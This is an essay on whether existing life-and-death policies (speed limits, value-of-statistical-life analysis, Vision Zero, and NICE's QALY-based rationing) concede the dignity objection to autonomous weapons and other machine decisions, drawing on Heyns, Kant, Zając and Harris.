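# Do existing life-and-death policies already concede the dignity objection to machine decisions?

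## The dignity objection and the charge of inconsistency

The dignity objection is that letting a machine decide who lives or dies wrongs people even when the machine decides more accurately than humans do. It took shape in the debate over autonomous weapons, which the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) defines as weapons that "select and engage targets without human intervention" once someone has turned them on.

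One reply to the dignity objection, the consistency argument, draws on civilian policy. Societies already decide who lives and who dies by rule or statistic. Governments set speed limits knowing that a higher limit means more deaths, health services refuse to pay for some treatments, hospitals rank patients when intensive-care beds run out, transplant systems allocate donor organs by formula, and legislatures have fixed death sentences by statute. Critics argue that people who accept these policies cannot reject machine decisions on dignity grounds alone.

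Dignity matters so much in this debate because better technology can answer other objections. If the complaint is that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from combatants, then, as Rosert and Sauer (2019) point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, weapons that can tell them apart become acceptable. Koch notes in *Human Dignity and "Autonomous" Robotics* that an appeal to dignity instead yields a prohibition that stays valid when the technology changes. In a 2012 passage that Lim (2019) quotes in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, the philosopher Peter Asaro likewise wants human review before any automated process uses lethal force, "even if measurably better than human performance".

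It is hard to say whether the wider public means anything so strict. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, measures principled opposition by asking people whether they agree with three statements, such as that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. None of the statements mentions how well the machine performs, so agreement doesn't show how many people would still object if the machine saved more lives.

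### Heyns's two questions

Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer at the University of Pretoria, called for national moratoria on autonomous weapons in 2013, when he was the United Nations expert on extrajudicial executions. He argued against even accurate ones in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017).

Heyns first asks "can they do it?", meaning whether autonomous weapons can choose targets at least as lawfully as soldiers do. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and it forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Because soldiers often break these rules, Heyns does not require perfection from machines. He proposes a test similar to the Turing test, in which experts try to tell the results of human targeting from those of machine targeting. He grants that a robot,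 which has no life to protect, can move closer to a stranger and fire only when the stranger fires, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot at once. Heyns doubts that software can weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, but he expects machines to comply with the law in a growing number of situations.

Many people end the inquiry there, but Heyns goes on to ask "should they do it?", assuming for this question that the weapon hits only people whom the law allows soldiers to kill. His argument starts from the right to life, which forbids arbitrary killing. Following Asaro, he holds that a killing is arbitrary unless a human being has deliberated about it. On this view, nobody has the authority to kill without deliberating, so nobody can give that authority to a machine. The programmer deliberates only about hypothetical cases, before the facts of the actual killing exist.

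Heyns then argues that the right to life protects a dignified life, not just biological survival. In his view, dignity entitles each person to be treated as a separate and irreplaceable individual. A machine that selects someone by calculation reduces that person to an object to be destroyed, and it also removes the chance, however slim, that the enemy will hold back. Heyns says a killing in war now has to pass two thresholds: the law must permit it, and a human must judge it warranted at that moment. Without the human, only the legal threshold remains. His example of restraint is Franz Stigler, a German pilot who in December 1943 escorted a damaged Allied bomber to safety, although shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross.

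Zając (2020) argues in *No Right To Mercy* that accurate targeting cannot be "arbitrary", because a process that reliably reaches the decisions legal experts would reach must be sensitive to the considerations those experts care about. That seems right if "arbitrary" means erratic. But Heyns partly means that no one has reasoned about the particular death, and reliability does not answer that objection. In that sense, though, the word adds little to the claim that a human ought to decide.

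The difficult case is a fully autonomous weapon that clearly outperforms soldiers and would spare many civilians. Heyns grants that banning it would lead to more deaths, but he still supports a ban. He argues that human rights law forbids torture even where torture would save people, and protects privacy even where this makes people somewhat less safe. He adds that accurate machines will still make mistakes, for which it may be impossible to hold anyone accountable. The torture analogy seems too weak for his argument. A ban on torture spares the victim, but under a ban on accurate autonomous weapons the lawful target may still be killed by a soldier, whose worse aim would put civilians at greater risk.

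Dignity may even be a reason to use the machine. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, imagines an officer in a just war who must capture a position. The only soldiers available are a company who will probably attack civilians, but the officer also has machines that distinguish civilians from fighters far more reliably. Kahn thinks the officer should send the machines, because attacks on civilians violate dignity in a more basic way than any contempt that using a machine expresses towards enemy fighters. The argument depends on this ranking of the two wrongs, which Kahn admits to asserting rather dogmatically. Still, the case challenges the assumption that dignity can only count against using machines.

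Heyns objects only to full autonomy. Where people keep "meaningful human control" over a weapon, he sees no special objection to using it and thinks there may even be a duty to do so. He can imagine that humans have enough control if they program the machine and keep a real power to override it, which is much less control than pulling the trigger. But he also extends his worry beyond war, asking why machines that are allowed to kill should not also rule on euthanasia, take over from courts or distribute resources. He wants meaningful human control to be a guiding principle for artificial intelligence in general. Because he objects to replacing human judgement wherever lives are at stake, he cannot dismiss critics' comparisons with hospital budgets as someone who objected only to weapons could.

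### Price and dignity

The idea of dignity in these arguments comes largely from Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he says that something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while something with dignity has no equivalent. Human beings have dignity, according to Kant, because they have autonomy. Ariadna Pop's *Autonomous weapons systems: a threat to human dignity?* (2018) warns that Kant meant by this the capacity to govern one's actions by universal moral principles, which is narrower than the current sense of freedom to make one's own choices. A Kantian would understandably distrust a calculation that treats lives as quantities, since it lets one life make up for the loss of another, as if lives had prices. But Pop finds nothing in Kant's account that singles out autonomous weapons, because any violent death destroys the victim's capacity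 for self-government. Those who object to machine decisions on grounds of dignity therefore need a further premise, and they have offered several.

### Three versions of the objection

On the *object version*, the wrong is that the victim counts as a thing or a quantity. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, whom Pop quotes, say that programming a robot to kill a human being "is to treat a rational being as if it were merely an object". Zając replies that soldiers fire at people as threats, not as objects, and that a lawful machine would do the same, perhaps less often, because it can take risks to capture someone alive. This is a fair answer when the target is dangerous. It is weaker for bystanders whose expected deaths an attacker enters into a calculation, and Heyns thinks the reduction to an object is clearest in their case.

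The *individual-consideration version* holds that the wrong lies in deciding beforehand and by category, without weighing the particular case. Heyns writes that developing an autonomous weapon means deciding to kill people "in advance, in the abstract, and based on hypothetical scenarios", and he finds the same fault in mandatory death sentences. By contrast, Duncan MacIntosh, a philosopher who defends some uses of weapons that nobody can recall after launch, argues that robots could apply the law without the biases of human officials, which he calls the perfection of the rule of law. This is an old disagreement about general rules, which treat like cases alike because they ignore most details of each case, and miss exceptions for the same reason.

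On the *human-decider version*, the wrong is that the decision is not made by a human being, who can grasp what a death means and can hold back. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) extends this well beyond weapons. It argues that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, a decision by a non-human can be an injustice even if human experts agree that it is right, because respect for dignity "requires a moral agent owning the decision". The same intuition appears in interviews about allocating donor kidneys, reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Most participants wanted a human to make the final decision, many of them even though they recognised flaws in human moral judgement and hoped that AI would correct some of those flaws.

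Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says that before taking a life, a person must truly understand its value and the significance of its loss. Zając doubts that more than a tiny fraction of soldiers have ever met this standard, and adds that nobody could check. He thinks the chance of mercy is the only part of the dignity case that doesn't depend on other arguments, and that even mercy burdens other people. For example, when Ulysses Grant saw retreating Confederate troops crowded near a bridge at Petersburg, Virginia, in April 1865, he could not bring himself to turn his artillery on them, and his own men had to fight those troops again within the week.

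*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that human judgement can be so far removed from the outcome that it no longer serves the purposes people want it for, including dignity. If so, it is not enough for dignity that a person once wrote the program.

Most statements of the objection combine these versions, and Heyns uses all of them within a few pages, but one version can apply to a case where another does not. Suppose an officer orders the shooting of everyone who crosses a certain line, and a soldier obeys, fully aware of what he is doing. Humans have decided, but nobody has weighed the particular case. Now suppose a machine takes in everything about the man in front of it, including his limp and his half-raised hand, and weighs it all before it fires. The man has received individual consideration, but no human has decided to kill him. A soldier may also study one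 enemy closely, understand what a death is, and kill him with the contempt one has for vermin. Only the object version explains what is wrong in that case. And passengers who draw lots for the last place in a lifeboat ignore one another's circumstances, but on most views they do not treat anyone as an object.

The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker describes a case that comes close to isolating the human-decider version of the objection. In *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018), he predicts that armed forces will prefer aircraft that can operate either under remote control or autonomously. Two strikes might then have the same target, missile and result, and differ only in whether someone had switched the aircraft to autonomous mode. Those who hold the human-decider version must say that one strike violated the victim's dignity and the other did not, and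 that only the side operating the aircraft can know which. Baker calls this awkward and an odd basis for regulating war, but not a refutation, since a voyeur who is never caught still violates privacy.

### The consistency argument

The critics' reply has the following steps.

1. According to the dignity objection, some feature of machine decisions about life and death makes them wrong, however accurate they are. The feature may be that they treat people as quantities, that they settle cases in advance and by category, or that no human being makes the decision.
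2. Existing life-and-death policies share that feature.
3. Those policies are morally acceptable.
4. So the feature does not by itself make a decision wrong.
5. So the dignity objection gives no sufficient reason to reject machine decisions.

Philosophers say that an argument *proves too much* when, if it were sound, it would also condemn practices that its defenders accept. Lim gives the example of supporting the dignity objection with the premise that anyone killed by a combatant without emotion dies disrespectfully. But some human soldiers lack the relevant emotions, and many others cannot attend to them while fighting, so the premise would rule out many soldiers as well as robots. Few opponents of autonomous weapons want that, so they have to amend the premise or drop it. Showing that an argument proves too much establishes that its defenders' commitments are inconsistent, but doesn't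 identify which one is mistaken.

The argument already appears in the debate over autonomous weapons. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins note in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that several complaints about these weapons, such as the missing personal relationship between killer and victim, seem to apply to accepted long-distance weapons too. Kahn makes the more general point that opponents have struggled to agree on a property that is common to all autonomous weapons, unique to them, and always incompatible with dignity. If the comparison includes hospitals and road rules, the property must be missing from those as well.

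Anyone who accepts the logic can still choose which premise to reject. If premises 2 and 3 are true, the objection fails. If premise 3 is false, the existing practices are wrong too, and the objection survives, but accepting it would require much larger reform than a weapons treaty. If premise 2 is false, the practices differ from machine decisions in some relevant way. Skerker and colleagues defend such a difference for soldiers. They argue that combatants give up their right not to be attacked only in favour of other moral agents, who can understand the value of a life, so an army that sends a robot breaks the terms on which its enemies made themselves liable to attack. Even if they are right, patients and motorists never agreed to such terms, so a defender of the objection who wants to protect them needs to find another difference.

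A policy that a human official applies mechanically from a table is a counterexample to the individual-consideration version of the objection but not to the human-decider version. The strength of the objection also matters. One acceptable case refutes an absolute prohibition, but not the view that the loss of dignity is a serious reason that other reasons can outweigh. Zając notes that Duncan Purves and two co-authors understood their own objection to autonomous weapons this way in 2015. Someone who holds this view can say that rationing, for example, involves an indignity that scarcity justifies. The critics would then have to show that the good done by machine decisions cannot justify the same indignity, or concede that the objection still has some weight.

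Premise 3 needs support because a practice can exist without being justified, yet it is the premise critics are most tempted to take for granted. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, recalls that slavery dates back to the ancient civilisations of Mesopotamia, India, China and Greece, and that people came to see it as an affront to dignity only from the nineteenth century. For most of that time, an appeal to settled practice would have counted in slavery's favour. "Society accepts it" can mean that the law allows a practice, that people put up with it because they have never noticed how it works, or that they have examined it and still think it right. Only acceptance after scrutiny lends premise 3 much support, and even that is not proof. A policy that has survived a challenge on grounds of dignity, for stated reasons, is therefore better evidence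 than one that nobody ever questioned.

The critics need to show less when they argue against a particular opponent. An opponent who endorses, on reflection, a formula that determines who gets treatment owes an explanation for objecting to machine decisions, whether or not the formula is just.

### Whose life, and what kind of rule

Two sets of distinctions bear on whether premise 2 is true, and the first concerns the victims. A *statistical life* is one that people expect to be lost or saved within a group before anyone can say whose it is. A county that salts its icy roads less often may expect two more deaths each winter, but in November nobody knows who will die. An *identified life* is the life of a particular person whom the decision-makers know to be at stake, such as a child at the bottom of a well. Writers on risk use *ex ante* for the standpoint before anyone knows whom a policy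 will harm and *ex post* for the standpoint afterwards. Autonomous weapons fit the distinction badly. Months before the attack, the programmer knows only that the weapon will kill people who match some description. When it fires, its sensors have detected a particular person, though perhaps no human knows who it is. Whether the life was statistical or identified depends on which of those moments counts as the decision.

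The other set of distinctions concerns how the criteria came about and who applies them. With a *written rule*, a legislature or committee states the criteria in words and a person applies them. That person may have *residual discretion*, the power to depart from the rule in a particular case. A *computed formula* turns facts about a case into a score. Anyone with access to the formula can look up its weights, so a patient's doctor could redo the sum by hand. A *learned model* is a program whose criteria come from data. Its developers choose the data and the goal of the training, but no legislator or committee wrote the criteria down, and they may be impossible to state in a form that a person could follow. The border between formulas and learned models is not sharp, because a committee may take the weights in its formula from a statistical analysis of past patients.

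Heyns draws a related distinction between automatic systems, which respond predictably to their surroundings, and autonomous ones, which sometimes do not, either because they learn or because war produces situations that no programmer foresaw. This differs from the distinction between learned models and systems that follow written rules. Once training has stopped, a learned model may give the same answer to the same input every time, even though nobody wrote down its criteria. A radar-guided gun on a ship can open fire without a human decision at that moment while following only rules that an engineer wrote.

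## Speed limits and the value of a statistical life

Speed limits involve the simplest trade-off of the policies that critics cite against the dignity objection. A higher limit shortens journeys but causes more deaths. An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, according to Overdrive's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025* (2026), and a limit of 20 miles per hour everywhere would probably have saved most of them. No state has such a limit, because hardly anyone would tolerate the longer journeys.

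Economists weigh deaths against hours by converting both into money. For deaths, they use the *value of a statistical life*. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, in a Federal Register notice (2026), describes it as what an individual would pay for "a small reduction of their risk of fatality". Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying from some hazard, so that one of them would die on average. If each would pay $100 to remove the risk, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The value of a statistical life in this example is therefore $10 million.

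Economists seldom need to ask people for such sums, because they can infer them from behaviour. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) starts from the observation that people already weigh safety when they choose jobs and buy products. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job with an added 1-in-10,000 risk of death, that wage demand also implies a value of $10 million per statistical life.

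The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million in analyses that use 2025 as their base year. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in a version that took effect in March 2026, shows the figure increasing from $9.1 million for 2012 as prices and real incomes rose. An analyst who expects a crash barrier to prevent two deaths therefore enters $28.4 million as a benefit and compares it with the barrier's cost.

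### The 65 mph limit

State legislatures don't usually calculate the value of a statistical life when they set speed limits, but economists can work out the value their choices imply. Congress imposed a national maximum of 55 mph in 1974 to save fuel. In 1987 it let states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstates, the long-distance highways outside cities, and forty states did so immediately. *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2002) uses this change to estimate how much travel time drivers in those states saved for each additional death.

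Drivers slow down in bad weather and on roads they think are dangerous, so a simple comparison of speeds with deaths would hide the harm that speed does. Ashenfelter and Greenstone therefore used only the differences in speed that came from the change in the law. They compared 21 states that adopted the higher limit with seven that kept 55 mph, and rural interstates with urban interstates and other main rural roads, where the 1987 law did not allow an increase.

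They found that the new limit raised speeds by about 3.5%, or 2 mph (revised to 4%, or 2.5 mph, in the published article). Fatality rates rose by roughly 35%. The states that adopted it saved about 125,000 hours of travel for each life lost.

A companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), gives the numbers behind this result. From 1982 to 1986, people spent 6.122 billion hours travelling on rural interstates in the adopting states, and 5,187 people died there, or one for every 1.18 million hours. The estimates imply that when deaths rose 10%, travel time fell 1% to 1.1%. Each extra death therefore corresponded to roughly a tenth of 1.18 million hours saved, or between 117,000 and 133,000 hours. At the average wage of $12.33 an hour, 125,000 hours are worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of perhaps a third.

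This is an upper bound on the value that the adopting states put on a statistical life. A state that valued one at $3 million would not have traded it for $1.54 million worth of time. The reasoning assumes that legislators knew about the trade-off and acted on the preferences of a fairly typical voter. Ashenfelter and Greenstone defend both assumptions. The National Research Council had published a widely circulated report in 1984 on how higher limits affect speeds and deaths, and none of the adopting states later went back to 55 mph. Ashenfelter and Greenstone also quote a report for Indiana's transport department, which says that setting limits "involves value judgments and trade-offs".

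That is decent evidence that states knowingly accepted extra deaths, as the consistency argument requires. It is much weaker evidence that anyone accepted a price. Ashenfelter and Greenstone estimated the value of time saved per death separately for each state, and their results ranged from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, a spread that chance alone could explain. If economists could not determine a state's price years later, its legislators are very unlikely to have chosen one.

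The price was also low by present standards. The 1997 figure of $1.54 million is about $3 million in today's money, around a fifth of the federal figure of $14.2 million per death. At the federal figure, the exchange would be worthwhile only if an hour of travel were worth at least about $114.

Counted in hours of life, the higher limit probably lost more time than it saved. The 125,000 hours saved for each additional death come to about fourteen years, and a driver who dies at 40 may lose another forty. The change can make sense only if a great many people prefer saving a few minutes to avoiding a very small risk, and the value of a statistical life is meant to measure that preference.

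The effect of a higher speed limit on deaths across a whole state is harder to establish than its effect on one type of road, because a higher limit on interstates may draw traffic away from more dangerous roads and free police to patrol them. Farmer (2019), in *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities*, studied interstates and freeways from 1993 to 2017 and found that raising a state's maximum limit by 5 mph was associated with 8.5% more deaths per mile travelled on those roads. Even so, states kept raising their limits. Congress repealed the national maximum in 1995, and by the end of 1997 only three states still had a 55 mph limit on rural interstates, while 26 allowed 70 or 75.

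### Vision Zero

Sweden's parliament took the opposite position in October 1997, when a large majority passed a road safety bill based on a policy called Vision Zero. Tingvall and Haworth (1999) give the policy's basic principle in *Vision Zero*: "It can never be ethically acceptable that people are killed or seriously injured" while moving within the road system. One of their rules for road designers is that "Life and health can never be exchanged for other benefits within the society". They don't use the word dignity, but their position is very close to Kant's claim that a human being has no equivalent they could be traded for.

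*This is Vision Zero*, a statement by the Swedish transport administration, Trafikverket, also appeals to consistency to support the policy. People take it for granted that nobody should die in accidents at work or in rail, sea and air travel. On this view, tolerating road deaths is the anomaly, and critics of the dignity objection are wrong to use it as their standard.

Vision Zero does not assume that drivers will stop making mistakes. Its designers try to keep the forces in a crash below what a human body can withstand, even if that means more crashes. Tingvall and Haworth count a junction as safe if no collision there can do lasting harm, and they note that it may have more collisions than a less safe one. They derive maximum speeds from the same idea, assuming well-designed cars and seat belts on everyone:

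| Type of road | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| Cars may hit pedestrians | 30 km/h |
| Cars may hit each other side-on at junctions | 50 km/h |
| Cars may meet head-on | 70 km/h |
| Neither side-on nor head-on collisions are possible | 100 km/h or more |

Under this policy, governments that want faster travel must first pay for safer roads. Drivers must obey the rules, but if they don't and people get hurt, the system's designers are responsible for changing it.

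Sweden rebuilt many of its roads. The leaflet *Vision Zero* (2020) lists roundabouts, safety cameras and barriers between opposing lanes among the important measures. The European Commission's *Country Profile Sweden* (2024) notes that the top motorway limit is lower than in most EU countries. According to Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026), the official statistics, 203 people died on Swedish roads in 2025, the fewest since the Second World War. That is 1.9 deaths per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with nearly 11 in the United States. The Swedish rate has fallen by 71% since 2000.

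Not all of this is due to Vision Zero. Trafikverket attributes the fall in deaths among car occupants to safer cars as well as better roads. *GNS möte nr 2 2026* (Mörk, 2026), the minutes of a meeting of Swedish road safety bodies, records an insurance researcher's estimate that better crash protection has cut the risk of death by 85% since the 1980s.

Sweden's speed limits do not live up to the principle. The most common limits on the roads where people died in 2025 were 70 and 80 km/h, and a limit of 80 fits Tingvall and Haworth's table only where cars cannot collide head-on. According to Mörk's minutes, many stretches still lack a barrier between opposing lanes, and the force of a crash there or at a poorly designed junction often exceeds what the body can tolerate. In Trafikverket's scenario for meeting the country's 2030 safety targets, municipalities lower the limit from 50 km/h to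 30 or 40 on 11,000 kilometres of town streets. Under the table, the limit should already have been 30 on any of those streets where cars can hit pedestrians.

Sweden could comply tomorrow by lowering its speed limits until it had built the barriers. Tingvall and Haworth note that reducing mobility is always an available way to make roads safe. Sweden hasn't done so, presumably because people want to get to work quickly. Its overall transport goal includes economic efficiency (Trafikanalys, 2026), which is hard to pursue without weighing safety against other things. The present target is to halve road deaths by 2030 from their 2017–2019 average, and according to Mörk's minutes, the country is behind schedule even for that.

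So Sweden also trades lives for mobility, though it loses fewer lives for the same mobility. That alone does not make Vision Zero a pretence. An American analyst who has weighed the costs properly can regard the remaining expected deaths as acceptable, whereas a Swedish road designer is supposed to treat each death as a fault in the system and try to prevent another like it. The same number of people might die in a given year under either attitude, but only the Swedish one gives officials a standing reason to keep making roads safer after the cheap improvements run out.

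### Which version a speed limit could offend

Under Vision Zero, it is wrong to trade lives for other goods but acceptable to use general rules and machines. Its speed limits depend on the category of road, and Tingvall and Haworth also recommend devices that limit a car's speed or stop a drunk person from driving it. Someone can therefore hold something like the object version of the dignity objection, on which the wrong is to treat people as quantities, while rejecting the other two versions.

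The human-decider version of the dignity objection gives little reason to complain about an ordinary speed limit, because legislators vote for it and drivers choose how fast to go beneath it. A stricter reading could require the people deciding to have a real understanding of what the loss of a life means, as Bonnie Docherty requires of anyone who takes one. Legislators voting on a highway bill may have seen only a percentage, so they might not meet that requirement. But a requirement that strict would rule out most public policy, and its defenders would do better to apply it only to decisions to kill.

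The individual-consideration version of the objection needs a person whose case went unheard. It looks more promising at first, because a speed limit is set in advance and is the same for an alert driver at noon as for a tired one at midnight. But when legislators vote on the limit, the people who will die are statistical lives, and nobody knows anything about them that could be weighed. Drivers can also still use some individual judgement, because a limit is only a maximum. Some slowed down on dangerous stretches, which complicated Ashenfelter and Greenstone's analysis.

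A defender of the limit may add that drivers, not the state, cause the deaths. That is fair when a drunk driver is doing twice the limit, but less convincing for the extra deaths after 1987, since many of the drivers involved were presumably travelling at speeds the new law had just permitted. Vision Zero rejects the argument entirely and holds the designers of the system "always ultimately responsible" for its safety.

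Of the 203 people killed on Swedish roads in 2025, 27 were pedestrians and 25 were cyclists. None of the nine children killed was travelling in a car, lorry or bus. People outside cars bear much of the risk of speed but get less of the benefit, which weakens the claim that everyone accepts the risk in return for a share of the gains.

The remaining version of the dignity objection is that machine decisions treat people as objects. A cost-benefit analysis of a speed limit does treat deaths as a quantity, on the same scale as hours and dollars.

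### Pricing a risk and pricing a person

Economists reply that the value of a statistical life is a price for reducing risk, not for a person. This reply has considerable merit. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk would not agree to die for $10 million, and might not agree for any sum. The calculation works only for small risks, so it can't yield a price for a whole life. It also doesn't govern rescues, since firefighters don't stop cutting a driver out of a wreck when the cost reaches $14.2 million. People also trade small risks for small benefits themselves, as when they drive across town for a better restaurant. A government that uses their valuations treats them as people with their own aims, which is at least one way of respecting them.

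The difficulty is that risks add up. Each of the 100,000 people in the example faces a tiny risk, but the chance that at least one of them dies is about 63%. If the same hazard threatens 100 million people, officials can expect about a thousand deaths and can be practically certain of hundreds. The government is therefore deciding how many people will die, even though each citizen is only putting a price on a small risk. It can still justify the decision to each of them beforehand by pointing out that they would have made the same trade. But this justification doesn't work for everyone. Ten million dollars is an average, and the risk also falls on people who would have paid $1,000 to remove it and on children, who were never asked.

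The reply therefore seems sound when the risk to each person is small and people run it for their own benefit, and it weakens as either condition fails. Suppose one known person faces certain death, instead of 100,000 people each facing a 1-in-100,000 risk. The expected number of deaths is still one, and an analyst could still value preventing it at $10 million. But that figure could no longer be justified by what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, and using it really would put a price on a person.

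The distinction also becomes harder to maintain when the price depends on who bears the risk. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applied what critics called a "senior discount" to people over 65 in its analysis of an air pollution plan. There was an outcry, and commentators quoted in the Federal Register notice say agencies have since avoided giving older people's lives a lower value. Much of the public evidently took the discount as a ranking of people, though an economist could say it described only how much people pay for safety at different ages.

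The Consumer Product Safety Commission faced a similar problem with children. Its 2024 guidance told analysts to test their results with a child's statistical life valued at twice an adult's, or about $26 million. The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and returned to a single figure for all ages. It said that the evidence came from a handful of surveys, that the value would absurdly halve on a person's eighteenth birthday, and that the higher figure could look like a way of inflating the benefits of regulation. It did not cite dignity, but a single figure has a moral advantage that the commission did not mention. Richer people can pay more for safety, so an agency that relied only on willingness to pay would give them more protection.

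If putting a price on life were itself the insult, removing the price should be an improvement. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing two major air pollutants, ozone and fine particles, which it links to early deaths. Umair Irfan, a journalist, described the agency as weighing regulations "without attaching a price tag to human life". Dignity played no part in this decision either. In its economic analysis of a rule on gas turbines, EPA (2026) argues that the old estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision", and says it will value these benefits again once it has enough confidence in the modelling.

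Critics did not see the change as a gain for human worth. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's method for valuing health risks, called a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented" (Carrier Management, 2026). An EPA spokesperson told Axios that declining to put a money value on health effects does not mean ignoring them (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026). That is true in principle, but false precision is a reason to publish a range rather than drop the money value altogether, as the agency did.

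The EPA expects the turbine rule to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by only 15 to 296 tons in 2032, so the rule itself matters less than the form of its analysis, which the agency could use for much larger rules. The EPA estimates that industry will save a net $33.8 million to $87 million over eight years, using a 3% discount rate, but it gives the health effects only as tons of emissions and a description of the diseases. Vision Zero also puts no price on lives, but it sets a limit on crash forces instead, which engineers can measure and officials can fail to meet. The EPA's analysis has no comparable limit, so a reader cannot tell how many early deaths would outweigh the savings.

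## Rationing treatment by quality-adjusted life years

A health service with a fixed budget makes trade-offs much like those of a road authority, but many of the people who stand to lose are already ill. If it buys an expensive cancer drug, it has less money for everyone else's care. To compare treatments as different as a cancer drug and a hip replacement, health economists measure the health each produces in *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs. A year in full health is one QALY, and a year in poorer health counts for less, on a scale where being dead scores 0 and states that people consider worse than death score below 0.

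Economists get these scores from surveys, and a change of method can alter which treatments look worthwhile. England changed its scoring in 2026. In *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, an article for the pharmaceutical industry's trade body, Lamb (2026) warns that the new scores could restrict access to medicines that improve patients' lives without prolonging them.

### From a ratio to a decision

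Suppose a new drug costs £60,000 more per patient than current care and adds four years of life at a quality score of 0.5. Each patient gains 4 × 0.5 = 2 QALYs, so the drug costs an extra £30,000 per QALY. A second drug, at the same extra cost, that raised a patient's score from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years without extending their life would also produce 2 QALYs and count as equally good value.

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) compares this figure with a threshold range before advising the National Health Service (NHS) whether to pay. For two decades the range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), NICE would normally recommend a medicine that cost less than £20,000 per QALY and did not regard one above £30,000 as cost-effective. Between the two figures, it also considered other factors, such as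 how uncertain the evidence was. On 1 April 2026 the range rose to £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. This change alone moved the drug in the example from the very top of the range to the middle.

The reason for the increase was largely commercial. NICE says the new thresholds "aim to support the life sciences sector and broader economy". Pharmaphorum's *UK pharma policy at a turning point* reports that they came at about the same time as a deal with the United States to eliminate tariffs on medicines. A commentary by occamresearch, *The £25,000 to £35,000 Answer*, calls the trade negotiation the catalyst and criticises the lack of a prior review of what the NHS would have to give up. NICE needed a direction from the health secretary to raise the threshold, on the principle that an elected government should decide how much a tax-funded service spends.

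NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year as a result. The industry's trade body estimates that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). But unless the NHS budget grows enough to cover the extra medicines, other patients will lose care, and nobody will be able to identify them.

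The committees that apply the threshold are not bound to the number. They have discretion both within the range and beyond it, as *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs* notes (an ICER is the extra cost per extra QALY). They can give more weight to health gains in the most severe diseases. If a committee counted each QALY from the example drug as 1.2 because the disease was severe, the 2 QALYs would become 2.4 and the cost would fall to £25,000 per QALY. NICE lists other grounds for paying more:

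- For treatments that can cure, it may value future costs and benefits differently, which raises the price the NHS will pay by about 10% on average.
- Where a disease involves significant health inequalities, it can accept a higher price, as it did for a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease.
- For ultra-rare diseases, it uses a threshold of £100,000 to £300,000, because companies struggle to develop and test medicines for so few people.

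These exceptions leave room for judgement, but they all concern kinds of disease or treatment. NICE does not rank individual patients by predicted benefit the way the British formula for donor livers does, and its committees do not weigh any one patient's circumstances.

NICE recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates, but in September 2026 it provisionally turned down lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV infection. Bone (2026), in *NICE rejects long-acting HIV prevention treatment lenacapavir for NHS use*, reports that NICE accepted that the injection reduces the risk of HIV more than preventive pills do. NICE rejected it because of its price, which Collins (2026), in *NICE fails to approve lenacapavir for HIV PrEP*, compares with a limit of roughly £30,000 per QALY. Nobody knows who will catch HIV because they couldn't get the injection, so the people harmed are as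 anonymous as future crash victims. When NICE refuses to fund a cancer drug, the committee still sees only averages, but the patients already have cancer and their doctors know their names.

### Counting lives or counting years

The philosopher John Harris attacked QALYs soon after economists began to promote them. In *QALYfying the value of life*, Harris (1987) accepts using them to choose between two treatments for the same patient. If someone would rather have one healthy year than three years of severe discomfort, the treatment that offers the healthy year is better for that person. But this preference does not justify using QALYs to choose between two people, because a patient who could live for three uncomfortable years has not agreed to die so that somebody else can have one healthy year.

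Harris imagines seven people who will all die without treatment. Six of them would gain one year each. The seventh, George, would gain seven years, from an operation that costs five times as much as any of the others. George's operation costs less per year of life, so a health service that maximised QALYs would choose it. Harris calls this sacrificing six lives for one. (At these prices, the money for George's operation would treat only five of the others, but that hardly weakens the objection.)

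Harris also argues that QALYs systematically disadvantage some people. Older people usually have fewer years to gain. An accident victim who would survive with paraplegia may lose out to someone who would recover fully but live only another five years, even if both are equally desperate to live. Harris calls this double jeopardy, because the first misfortune becomes a reason for inflicting a second. If members of one race or sex do worse after some operation, a policy of maximising QALYs will also tend to favour everyone else.

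Harris's own principle is that "each life counts for one and that is why more count for more". He takes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin the idea that the state owes all its citizens equal concern and respect, and concludes that it should save as many lives as it can, not as many years of life. Harris does not rest this on dignity, but he comes close to the object version of the dignity objection when he says that QALYs give weight to units of time and not to the people who live through them. He objects to what the QALY formula measures, but his alternative also involves counting. If a hospital can save either five people or one, Harris wants it to save the five, and a computer could do that sum as well as a doctor.

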